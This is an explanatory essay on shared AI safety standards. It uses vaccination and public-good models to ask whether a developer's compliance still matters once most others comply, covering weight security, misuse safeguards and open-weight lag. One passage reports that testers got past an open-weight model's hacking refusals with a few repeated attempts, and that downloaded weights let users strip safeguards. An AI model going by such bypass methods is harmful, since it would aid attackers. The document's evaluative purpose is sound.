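# Shared AI safety standards: how protection depends on the share of developers who adopt them, and whether to keep complying once enough others do

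## What shared AI safety standards are and why others' adoption matters

A shared AI safety standard is a rule for evaluating, securing or releasing AI models that applies to several developers. Some are voluntary promises by companies, and some are now law. They exist to make certain disasters less likely, such as a biological attack that a terrorist group plans with a model's help. Most of the people such a disaster would hurt are not customers of any AI company. How much a standard protects them depends on how many of the developers who could cause the disaster follow it.

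Suppose six companies can each build a model that would help a small group make a biological weapon. Five of them follow a common security rule that requires them to keep their models' weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy of the model) on closely guarded machines, so that a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service would struggle to steal them. The sixth company has not adopted the rule. Guarding weights this closely costs money and slows researchers down, and the company's managers point out that five-sixths of the industry already does it. The question is whether the sixth company must still join.

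That depends partly on how thieves behave. One stolen copy is enough, so a thief who can't break into five companies will try the sixth, and the five companies' efforts will have done little to protect the public. A different rule could have the opposite result. Suppose the five companies report attempted misuse of their models to a government office, and nearly every criminal group that tries one model also tries several others. The office would then learn almost as much from five companies' reports as from six. The sixth company's contribution would hardly matter, so its managers would have a much better case for staying out. Whether that case is good enough is a moral question, and it becomes hard only when the sixth company would in fact add little.

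### Evaluations, security and frameworks

An evaluation standard specifies which dangerous abilities a developer must test for, when, and how thoroughly. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, contains one. Developers who sign the code agree to set measurable tiers of model capability for each large-scale risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

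A security standard is a rule about protecting the model from theft or tampering. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul accepted a loose one. They committed to investing in cybersecurity and in safeguards against untrustworthy insiders to protect unreleased model weights.

A frontier safety framework is broader than either. In it, a company sets out how it will identify and handle severe risks from its most capable, or "frontier", models. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is typical. A model crosses its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model would cross the higher "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it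 enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The frameworks are similar but not identical. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies, compares twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, eleven cover the security of weights, and nine set capability thresholds. Eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven include an intention to test models in ways that draw out their full abilities. Adoption can therefore look nearly universal when counted by who has a framework, even though fewer companies have made some of the specific commitments.

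A framework is also one company's document, and it becomes part of a shared standard only because other developers have agreed to write one too. At present, the frameworks mostly share a form. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so two companies can both keep their commitments while accepting quite different risks. The common security rule in the case of the six developers is simpler than anything now in force.

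### How the present standards arose

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a shared promise, the Seoul commitments. The sixteen included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Four more companies have joined since.

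In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; copy held by AGORA), each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised to assess its models' risks before deploying them and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the signatory would not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments are voluntary, and signatories may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. The text contains no clause that releases a signatory because others have fallen short, or that makes anyone's promise conditional on a minimum number of participants.

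The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) covered the three detailed policies that existed that August, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had frameworks, more than double the number a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

Legislators meanwhile made the practice mandatory. California's Senate Bill 53, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The California law lets companies decide much of what their frameworks contain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the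 state as trusting developers to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving public bodies the power to check what they report. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the California requirement.

These laws and the Seoul text have a common core. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from a Washington think tank, compares nine schemes: six state bills, the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call on developers to adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and mitigate their models' risks. They differ far more in which developers and risks they cover.

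METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, named twelve developers with a framework in December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Ten of these were among the original sixteen signatories, and Magic and Nvidia were among the four that joined later. Ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories still had no published framework for severe risks. Of those eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and the other six had published nothing similar.

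The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which is not a Seoul signatory, released a risk management policy on 3 December 2026, bringing the total on the list to at least thirteen. Other companies may also have published policies during 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek sorts its unreleased models into three tiers by comparing them with the strongest models already available, and a new ethics committee must approve any release of weights from the upper two.

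### Protection as a public good

Economists call something a public good if nobody can keep people who have not paid for it from enjoying it (it is non-excludable) and one person's enjoyment leaves just as much for everyone else (it is non-rival). In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as global examples. Ocean fish stocks do not qualify because they are rival, since a fish that one fleet catches is gone for the others, and satellite networks do not qualify because the operator can exclude anyone who does not subscribe.

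Lower risk from AI passes both tests fairly well. If good security keeps a dangerous model out of criminal hands, people around the world are safer, including those who have never paid for an AI product and the staff and shareholders of a developer that spent nothing on security. But a company can keep the means of producing that safety, such as an evaluation method, to itself or share them only with chosen partners. It may sometimes have good reason to do so. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also makes models more capable, so sharing it widely may spread abilities with military uses.

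When a jointly produced benefit reaches everyone, some can free ride, meaning they take the benefit without contributing to it. Calling this free riding leaves open whether it is wrong. Blomquist and colleagues think that markets may supply too little AI safety for this reason, because a company bears the cost of its safety measures while most of the benefit goes to people it does no business with. They also describe an exception, which economists call a privileged group, in which one actor has enough resources, and enough to gain, that it may supply a public good whatever anyone else does. They have powerful states in mind. A very large developer with a great deal to lose from an industry-wide disaster might be in a similar position, though that extends their point.

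Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling AI safety a collective responsibility could let the few companies and governments with real leverage avoid individual scrutiny. This warning is especially relevant to AI because a handful of firms build the most capable models, whereas a stable climate depends on billions of people. Each contributor's actions are much easier to see when there are only six.

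Complying also brings a developer some private benefit. Securing model weights protects trade secrets, and careful testing catches faults that would have driven customers away. Suppose, with invented figures, that proper security costs a company $40 million a year and saves it $25 million a year in expected losses from theft. If the security also spares the public $200 million a year in expected harm, it is worth having, but the company has no commercial reason to pay for it because it would lose $15 million a year.

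The two benefits depend differently on what other companies do. The $25 million stays about the same whether or not rivals comply, though it might rise if thieves turn to this company because the others have become hard to steal from. The $200 million can shrink almost to nothing, for two opposite reasons. Rivals may have been so careful that little danger remains, or one of them may have been so careless that criminals already have an equally dangerous model. A company that says its own compliance no longer matters could be describing either situation, and the two call for very different responses.

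### Adoption share, threshold and surplus

The adoption share is the fraction of relevant developers that follow a standard in practice. It depends on which developers are included, what counts as following the standard, and whether developers are weighted equally. In December 2025, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories, or 60 percent, had frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine leading developers, urged four of them in July 2026 to publish a full framework: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Counting the other five as adopters gives a share of five in nine, or six in nine if DeepSeek's new policy counts as a full framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks, so a share weighted by the capability of each company's models would be higher still.

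None of these figures fully measures adoption, because a company can publish a framework and fail to follow it. The set of relevant developers also changes over time. Bengio and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that models with freely downloadable weights trailed the leading closed models by less than a year. Six companies that all comply might be the only ones able to build a model with some dangerous ability this year, but if a dozen can build one next year, those six would make up only half of the relevant developers.

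Some standards may have a protection threshold, an adoption share above which further compliance adds little or no protection. Suppose the threshold for the six developers is four. If exactly four comply, each is a pivotal participant, because the group would fall below the threshold if any one of them left. If five comply, each is a surplus participant, because any one of them could leave and the remaining four would still provide the protection. But if two of the five leave, the protection fails, even though either could have left alone without doing harm.

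The first question is how much protection a given share of adopters provides, and whether a particular standard has a threshold at all. The second is what a developer owes once enough others comply. Below the threshold, a developer has a straightforward reason to comply, because people will be less safe if it does not. Above the threshold, that reason weakens or disappears, and any duty to continue has to rest on something else, such as fairness to the companies still carrying the burden or a promise the developer has made. Companies already tie their own restraint to what others do. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached danger limits, in some cases citing conditions about competitors.

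The best-studied parallel is vaccination. A vaccine protects the person who receives it and makes them less likely to infect others, so once enough people are immune, an outbreak dies out even though some remain unvaccinated. Epidemiologists have calculated how many people must be immune for this to happen with a range of diseases, and philosophers have long debated what obligation an unvaccinated person has once their community has reached that level.

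## How collective protection grows with the share of adopters

Whether a developer's compliance with a safety standard can ever become unnecessary depends on whether protection levels off once enough developers comply. Vaccination works this way, because once enough people are immune to a disease, vaccinating one more does little for anyone else. Many other joint efforts have no such point. For example, if landowners on a low-lying island each build the dike along their own shore, they are only as safe as the lowest stretch, so the last one to build can add more protection than all the others.

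Economists describe the difference with a formula that calculates everyone's protection from each participant's contribution. In a 1983 paper, Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions to a public good need not simply add up. His short 1985 correction, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives the formula for the island's case and for the cases between it and simple addition.

### Four ways of combining efforts

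Let x₁ to x₆ be the contributions of six participants, and X the protection that everyone gets as a result.

In the additive case, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆. If six neighbours each put £100 into a fund for sandbags, each contribution buys the same number of sandbags, but safety may not rise as evenly. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian imagines a city wall whose strength is the sum of its builders' efforts, and assumes that each extra unit of strength improves the chance of a successful defence by less than the one before. If each of six builders halves the chance of a breach that would otherwise be certain, the first lowers it by 50 percentage points and the sixth by less than two.

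In the threshold case, X is zero until m participants contribute, and has its full value from then on. Suppose six people find a car in a ditch, and it takes four to push it out. The first three to push achieve nothing, the fourth gets the car moving, and the fifth and sixth only make the work lighter. If only four people push, all four are pivotal, so the fourth deserves no more credit than the others.

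The island is a weakest-link case, where the level of protection is the smallest of the six contributions, X = min(x₁, …, x₆). Suppose all six landowners start with dikes one metre high and raise them to three metres one at a time. The island's protection stays at one metre until the sixth landowner builds, because the sea can still come in over any dike that hasn't been raised. It then rises to three metres.

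The opposite is the best-shot case, where X = max(x₁, …, x₆). Varian's example is a city with several walls, of which only the highest matters. Another example is six lost walkers who all try to phone for help. One call that gets through is enough, and later calls add nothing unless they give the rescuers a better location.

If each participant contributes either fully or not at all, the best-shot and weakest-link cases are thresholds at the two extremes. In a group of six, best-shot protection needs only one contributor, while weakest-link protection needs all six.

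Real cases often mix the additive and weakest-link patterns. Hirshleifer's intermediate formula weights each contribution by its rank, with the heaviest weight on the smallest, and adds the results. Equal weights give the additive case, and putting all the weight on the smallest contribution gives the weakest link. For example, contributions of 1, 3 and 3 with weights of 1, ½ and ¼ give a total of 3.25. If the smallest contributor goes from 1 to 3, the total rises by 2. If one of the others goes from 3 to 5 instead, it rises by only 0.5. The same extra effort raises the total four times as much when it comes from the participant who was doing least.

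The same activity can also be a threshold problem at one level and a weakest-link problem at another. A country could stop smallpox within its borders without vaccinating every resident. But eradicating it worldwide took the cooperation of every country, so Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* treats eradication as a weakest-link problem. Smallpox persisted longest in Somalia, until 1977, and countries that had long been free of it still had to worry about whether Somalia would succeed.

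### Deriving the herd immunity threshold

Epidemiologists start from the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If R₀ is 3, one case leads to three, then nine, then 27. Now suppose that a fraction v of the population is immune and that everyone mixes at random. Of the three people whom a patient would have infected, a fraction v cannot catch the disease, so the patient infects 3 × (1 − v) people on average. The outbreak shrinks if that number is below one. For any R₀, the condition is:

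R₀ × (1 − v) < 1

Dividing by R₀ gives 1 − v < 1/R₀, and rearranging gives:

v > 1 − 1/R₀

The more contagious a disease is, the larger the share of people who must be immune to reach the threshold. For an R₀ of 3, the threshold is about 67%. For an R₀ of 15, which is in the usual range for measles, it is about 93%.

So far this counts immune people, and a vaccine does not always make its recipient immune. If it works with probability e, then vaccinating a fraction c of the population makes a fraction e × c immune. That has to exceed 1 − 1/R₀, so the required coverage is:

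c > (1 − 1/R₀)/e

With a vaccine that works 90% of the time, the required coverage for an R₀ of 3 rises from 67% to 74%. For an R₀ of 15, it would be 104%, which is impossible. Fine, Eames and Heymann state the general rule in *Herd Immunity*: if the vaccine's effectiveness is below 1 − 1/R₀, vaccinating the whole population will not eliminate the infection. For an R₀ of 15, the measles vaccine is only slightly above this minimum. *Mobility between communities can reduce the impact of measles intervention*, a modelling study, puts the reduction in onward transmission at 95% after one dose and 96% after two. At that R₀, those figures imply a required coverage of about 98% and 97%.

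The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch derives the same formula by assuming a vaccine that cuts transmission by a given fraction. The formula therefore holds whether the vaccine works completely in some people or partially in everyone. Something similar would hold for a safety standard with a threshold. If adopters follow the standard only some of the time, more developers have to adopt it, and if adopters follow it badly enough, even universal adoption won't be enough.

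### Why clusters break the formula

The derivation depends on random mixing. Suppose R₀ is 3 and 80% of a town's 1,000 residents are immune, well above the threshold of 67%. If the 200 others are scattered evenly, each case infects 0.6 people on average and an outbreak dies out. But if those 200 all belong to one congregation and mix only with one another, the town's immunity rate is still 80%, yet each early case among them infects three people, as it would if nobody in the town were immune.

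Truelove, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination*, calculate how much difference this makes in less extreme cases. They multiply R₀ by a factor, φ, that measures how much more likely than average an unvaccinated person's contacts are to be unvaccinated. The threshold becomes 1 − 1/(R₀ × φ). In one of their examples, with an R₀ of 15 and strong clustering, φ is about 1.7 and the threshold rises from 93% to 96%. The share of people who can safely go without immunity therefore falls by about two-fifths, from 6.7% to 3.9%.

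Truelove and colleagues also simulated the arrival of one measles case in populations of 100,000 people, 95% of them successfully vaccinated. Without clustering, practically none of the simulations produced an outbreak, defined as infection of at least 5% of the susceptible people. With strong clustering, 23% did. Clustering made far less difference at 85% coverage, where outbreaks were already likely, than at 95%, which should be enough to prevent them according to the simple formula.

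This has happened repeatedly in the Netherlands, where national vaccination rates are high but some religious and philosophical communities have many unvaccinated children. In *Estimating the risk and spatial spread of measles in populations*, Munday, Atkins and colleagues (2024) studied an outbreak in 2013 and 2014 that infected about 30,000 people. They built a network of all Dutch schools, linking two schools if siblings attended both, and found that schools with low vaccination rates were closely connected to one another. Their simulations reproduced the places where cases had occurred with a sensitivity of 0.94 (1 would be perfect). The sensitivity fell to 0.26 when they replaced each school's vaccination rate with an average based on where its pupils lived, which hid differences between schools.

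American figures have the same pattern. According to *Modeling the Impact of MMR Vaccination Strategies on Measles Outbreaks in Texas*, 94.3% of Texas kindergarteners had the measles vaccine in the 2024–25 school year, but only 82.0% did in Gaines County, which had an outbreak in 2025. Kumar and Lo (2026), in *Re-emergence of vaccine-preventable diseases in the post-elimination era*, note that the United States had more measles cases in 2025 than in any year since it eliminated the disease, yet fewer than 1% of counties had 20 or more.

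Uneven coverage can also help if it is concentrated among the people most likely to spread the disease. Fine and colleagues describe a population with a high-risk group, in which each case infects five others in the group, and a low-risk group, in which each case infects one. Under the simple formula, an R₀ of 5 means vaccinating 80% of everyone. In theory, vaccinating 80% of the high-risk group alone is enough to prevent outbreaks. If that group is half the population, the required coverage drops to 40%. Protection therefore depends on who is immune as well as how many people are. The share of AI developers who adopt a standard has the same limitation as a national vaccination rate, because it is five out of six whether the sixth developer is a minor one or the one thieves most want to steal from.

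### Why the threshold is not a cliff

A threshold sounds like an edge, with safety on one side and disaster on the other. Herd immunity is gentler than that.

Much of the protection comes before immunity reaches the threshold. In the standard model of a single outbreak with random mixing and an R₀ of 3, about 94% of people catch the disease if nobody is immune. If half the population is immune, about 58% of the rest catch it. At 60% immunity the figure is 31%, and at 67% it is close to zero. Early vaccinations help, but those just short of the threshold help most, because a few extra percentage points of immunity there greatly reduce the spread.

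Falling slightly short of the threshold for collective protection does not cause immediate catastrophe. *A Measles Epidemic Threshold in a Highly Vaccinated Population* (Wallinga, Heijne and Kretzschmar, 2005) estimated how many Dutch people were susceptible to measles, and how many caught it, in each of 28 years. Major outbreaks occurred only in years that began with more than about 4.3% of the population susceptible. Some years above that level had only minor outbreaks, but major outbreaks became likelier and larger as the excess grew. They involved about 1.6 infections for each susceptible person above the threshold.

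Above the threshold, outbreaks die out without becoming epidemics, but more immunity still makes them smaller. Suppose R₀ is 15 and 94% of people are immune, just above the 93% threshold. Each case then infects 0.9 others on average, so a traveller who brings in the disease starts a chain with an expected total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10 cases. At 97% immunity, each case infects 0.45 others, and the expected total is less than two. Wallinga and colleagues found that minor outbreaks in the Dutch data also tended to be larger in years when immunity was closer to the threshold.

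Nobody knows exactly where the herd immunity threshold is. R₀ varies between populations, records of coverage are unreliable, and clusters of unvaccinated people are hard to find. Fine and colleagues therefore advise managers of vaccination programmes to aim for 100% coverage in most circumstances, knowing they will fall short but hoping to reach the real threshold. A person who declines a vaccine because the country is "above the threshold" is trusting that estimate more than the programme's managers do.

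### When one theft is enough

Under the strict weakest-link formula, the first five landowners add no protection, which understates the value of partial adoption for most kinds of security. Better security makes theft less likely, but it doesn't determine whether a theft happens. A less strict version of the formula, with invented figures, is closer to the problem of guarding model weights.

Suppose each of six developers has a 5% chance of suffering a damaging theft over some period if it complies with a security standard, and a 50% chance if it does not. Assume that the thefts are independent of one another, and that a single one does all the harm, since a thief with one dangerous model has little need of a second. If k developers comply, the chance that all six escape theft is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, times 0.5 multiplied by itself 6 − k times. The chance of at least one theft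 is whatever remains:

1 − 0.95ᵏ × 0.5⁶⁻ᵏ

| Developers complying | Chance of at least one theft | Reduction due to the latest adopter (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | – |
| 1 | 97.0% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 94.4% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 89.3% | 5.1 |
| 4 | 79.6% | 9.6 |
| 5 | 61.3% | 18.3 |
| 6 | 26.5% | 34.8 |

Each new adopter adds more protection than the one before. Every adoption multiplies the chance that everyone escapes by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, so the gain is larger when that chance is already high. The first adopter raises it from under 2% to about 3%. The sixth and last raises it from 39% to 74%, a gain about 25 times as large.

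At every level of adoption in the table, the public becomes less safe when a complying developer leaves. If all six comply and one leaves, the chance of a theft rises from 26% to 61%. If five comply and one leaves, it rises from 61% to 80%. A developer's compliance here reduces the risk most when the other five already comply, so a company is wrong to treat "five-sixths of the industry already does this" as a reason to stop.

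Different assumptions can make this result stronger or weaker. Thieves who find five companies hard to rob will probably concentrate on the sixth. If that raises the sixth company's risk from 50% to 90%, the chance of at least one theft with five adopters is 92% instead of 61%, and the last adopter lowers it by 66 percentage points. The result also depends on how much harm a second theft would add to the first. If every theft does separate harm, perhaps because each stolen model has a different dangerous ability, the relevant measure is the expected number of thefts. In this additive case, the number falls by 0.45 with each adopter, from 3 with none to 0.3 with all six, so the first adopter reduces the expected harm as much as the last.

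New developers increase the risk even if they all comply. With twelve compliant developers instead of six, the chance of at least one theft rises from 26% to 46%. Varian finds a related effect in a model where participants choose how much effort to make. In the weakest-link case, reliability depends on whoever finds effort most burdensome, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very burdensome. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that the more AI companies act independently on imperfect knowledge, the more likely one of them is to do something harmful by mistake, even if they all mean well.

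### The test for surplus participants

On a graph of collective protection against the number of adopters, the additive case is a straight line, because every adopter adds the same amount. In the theft example, the line starts almost flat and keeps getting steeper. In both cases no participant is surplus, because a developer that drops out always reduces protection. In the case of the car in the ditch, the line jumps at four people and then stays level, so a fifth can leave without harm. In a pure best-shot case, the line is level from the first adopter onwards.

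Where the line is level at the beginning, adopters add no protection yet, but they are not surplus. Suppose five of an island's six landowners have raised their dikes. The island is still exposed, and any one of the five could lower their dike again without making it less safe. But the island would need all five dikes if the sixth landowner ever raised theirs.

Many lines bend gradually. Suppose each of the six companies that report attempted misuse has an even chance of spotting a given criminal group, independently of the others. Five companies would spot it 97% of the time, and six would spot it 98% of the time. The sixth company adds about 1.6 percentage points, almost the same as the first adopter adds in the theft example. But the line in the theft example gets steeper, so the first company's effort to secure its weights will be worth more if others follow. The line for misuse reporting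 has almost stopped rising by the sixth company. Whether 1.6 points is small enough to ignore depends on how bad the crime would be.

The number of participants matters too. Giubilini (2020) observes in *Vaccination ethics* that one person's failure to contribute is very unlikely to compromise herd immunity. That is plausible in a country of millions, but in an industry of six developers, each one is 17% of the total. If a standard had a threshold of 93%, like herd immunity to measles, five adopters would fall short of it and all six would be needed.

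So a developer that wants to claim its compliance isn't needed has to show that protection from its particular standard rises with adoption but levels off before every developer has adopted it, and that adoption would still be past that point if it left.

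## Which AI safety standards have a protection threshold

Developers could agree on rules for guarding model weights, preventing misuse, testing models, pacing research, and building AI agents that deal with other agents. Each rule addresses a different danger, so protection rises differently with adoption under each. One developer's compliance could therefore add no protection under one rule but determine whether there is enough adoption to provide protection under another.

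### Guarding model weights

The theft example assumed that all six developers' models were equally dangerous. In practice some developers are ahead of others, and a thief who steals from a company that is a year behind gets a less advanced model.

Suppose that in January the leading developer builds the first model that could help design a new pathogen, and that four others build one in March, May, October and the following March. If the first three developers guard their weights well but the fourth does not, thieves cannot steal such a model until October, a delay of nine months. If the leader is careless too, there is no delay. If the first four are careful and only the fifth is careless, the delay is fourteen months. The fifth developer's security adds nothing while the fourth is careless, but like that of the first landowners to raise their dikes, its contribution is not surplus, because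 it will matter once the others are careful too.

This is close to a weakest-link good, except that a careless developer does more damage the nearer it is to the frontier. One that is several years behind does little damage for now.

Rival developers, and the governments that back them, may try to steal a model's weights. Some AI systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons and AI itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, recommends that every frontier developer with such a system make it very hard to steal, even for well-resourced attackers. Anthropic expects this to require roughly the fourth of five security levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The exact requirement would depend on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide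 safety regime, so those inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights.

Presumably the reasoning is that a member who stole a rival's model would still have to apply the regime's safeguards to it. If so, a new member leaves thieves with one fewer easy target and the other members with one fewer possible thief to defend against.

The number of members matters less here than who is still outside the regime. Suppose the intelligence services of two states could each break into any AI company that lacks the best security, while criminal gangs could not get past much cheaper defences. If one state and its companies join, developers still need the best security against the other state. They can rely on the cheaper defences only when both states have joined, and if either leaves, everyone else must pay for the best security again.

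The regime has to be "credible" because a developer that relaxes its defences when its rivals sign up is trusting them not to cheat, and nobody can undo a theft. Anthropic presents the idea as a recommendation for the whole industry and does not promise to follow it alone. The idea does not help with models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, because the likely thieves include terrorists, who would never join a regime.

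### Safeguards against misuse

Someone who wants a model's help with a crime usually doesn't need to steal the model, because they can open an account. Developers therefore train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), watch for suspicious activity and ban users. But these measures cover only the developer's own models, so a user who is refused can go to another company.

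How much protection partial adoption gives depends on how persistent would-be criminals are. Suppose six developers each offer an equally capable model, and that adopters' models never help with a crime while the others always do. If each would-be criminal tries one model at random and then gives up, every adopter adds the same amount of protection. If each tries two, a single adopter stops nobody, three adopters stop 20% of them, five stop 67%, and six stop them all. If each will try all six, the standard stops them only once every developer has adopted it. The most dangerous users are probably among the most persistent.

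Protection does not level off before the sixth adopter in any of these cases, so none of them leaves room for a surplus participant.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make the problem worse. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses monitoring, classifiers and bans, because they all require control over who uses the model. Training a model to refuse still has some effect, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get round the refusals.

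Some open-weight models have safeguards that are harder to bypass through prompting than others. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, found signs of this in Z.ai's GLM-5.2. However, NIST cautions that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards no matter how robust they are.

This makes open release different from an ordinary failure to adopt a standard. A company that offers an unguarded model through its own website can add safeguards to it when it later joins, but a company that has published a model's weights can only make its later models safer. The standard may also not cover companies that publish weights. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,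 it didn't*.

### Marginal risk

If a dangerous ability is already freely available, one more model with that ability may make little difference. The usual measure of this is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what already available models and tools make possible:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

Suppose a criminal group has a 10% chance of shutting down a hospital's computers with the tools it has now, and a 30% chance with the help of a new, unguarded model. The model's marginal risk is 20 percentage points. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, the group's chance is 30% whether or not the new model comes out, so the marginal risk is zero even though the hospital is no safer.

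A marginal risk of zero can therefore mislead in the same way as a claim that one's compliance no longer matters. Suppose two companies each offer an unguarded model of this kind through their websites, and no open-weight equivalent exists. Neither company would reduce the risk by adding safeguards alone, because criminals would use the other's model. But if both added safeguards, the risk would fall from 30% to 10%.

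The measure can also hide a gradual increase. If five models come out one after another and each raises the group's chance of success by four percentage points, every developer can report a small marginal risk even though the total has risen from 10% to 30%.

A fixed baseline, like the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's "High" threshold, avoids this second problem. Measured from a fixed baseline, the fifth model in the series adds 20 points instead of four. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and its example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But a fixed baseline can require expensive safeguards for abilities that anyone can already download. It is better for measuring how much danger AI has created in total, while a moving baseline better shows what one developer's decision would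 change today. Some companies now refer to marginal risk in their policies on what they will do if competitors lack safeguards.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

The marginal risk of dropping safeguards from a closed model depends heavily on how far ahead of the best open-weight model it is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and had grown by a day every day since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

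Other estimates are longer. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026 (*Open-weight models*). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the frontier.

The choice of tests may explain some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models* compares models on 17 benchmarks and reports a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The difference may arise because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

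In hacking, open-weight models seem to lag the best closed models by around half a year. AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the best closed models of six to seven months before. The most recent test is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi performed about as well in simulated attacks on computer networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, so AISI concluded in December that the gap had broadly held.

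Most of these figures fall between three and eight months. If every closed developer safeguards its models against misuse and open-weight developers keep publishing theirs at the present pace, the safeguards will delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about that long. AISI describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare, for instance by using the best closed models to find weaknesses before attackers have models as good.

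A model a few months behind the leading ones can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each. Switching to such a model can also save attackers money. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The safeguards of a closed developer at the frontier are therefore still very much needed. If it dropped them, criminals would gain several months of progress at once. A closed developer whose best model only equals the best open one has a stronger case that its safeguards add little, because protection at that level of ability has already failed.

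The same lag limits the benefit of protecting models from theft, because criminals gain little by stealing a closed model once an equally capable one is free to download.

### Common evaluations

An evaluation standard protects people indirectly, by giving companies and governments information about models. If each developer tests its models in its own way, a high score may come from a more dangerous model or from an easier test. If only one developer adopts a common test, there are no other results to compare with its own. Results can be compared once two developers use the test, and the comparison improves as more adopt it.

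Each additional developer improves the estimate by less, however. Suppose a government wants to know how quickly frontier models are becoming better at biology, and each developer's results are an independent and equally noisy measurement. The uncertainty in the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of developers. Going from two developers to three reduces it by 18%, and going from five to six reduces it by 9%. For this purpose, the sixth developer might well be unnecessary, like the sixth company that reports attempted misuse.

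But five companies' scores cannot show what a sixth company's model can do. If the government wants to know whether any model on the market could help someone make a weapon, each untested model leaves a gap. The gap is worse when a company refuses testing because it expects bad results than when it refuses to save money. A common evaluation can therefore have enough participants to measure a trend and still miss the most dangerous model.

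Outside testers can sometimes fill the gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the best closed models. The two institutes could make that judgment because they had comparable results for other developers' models. AISI's work on the open-weight lag also depends on comparable results. AISI used only 70 of its 96 short hacking tasks so that it could compare new models with older ones.

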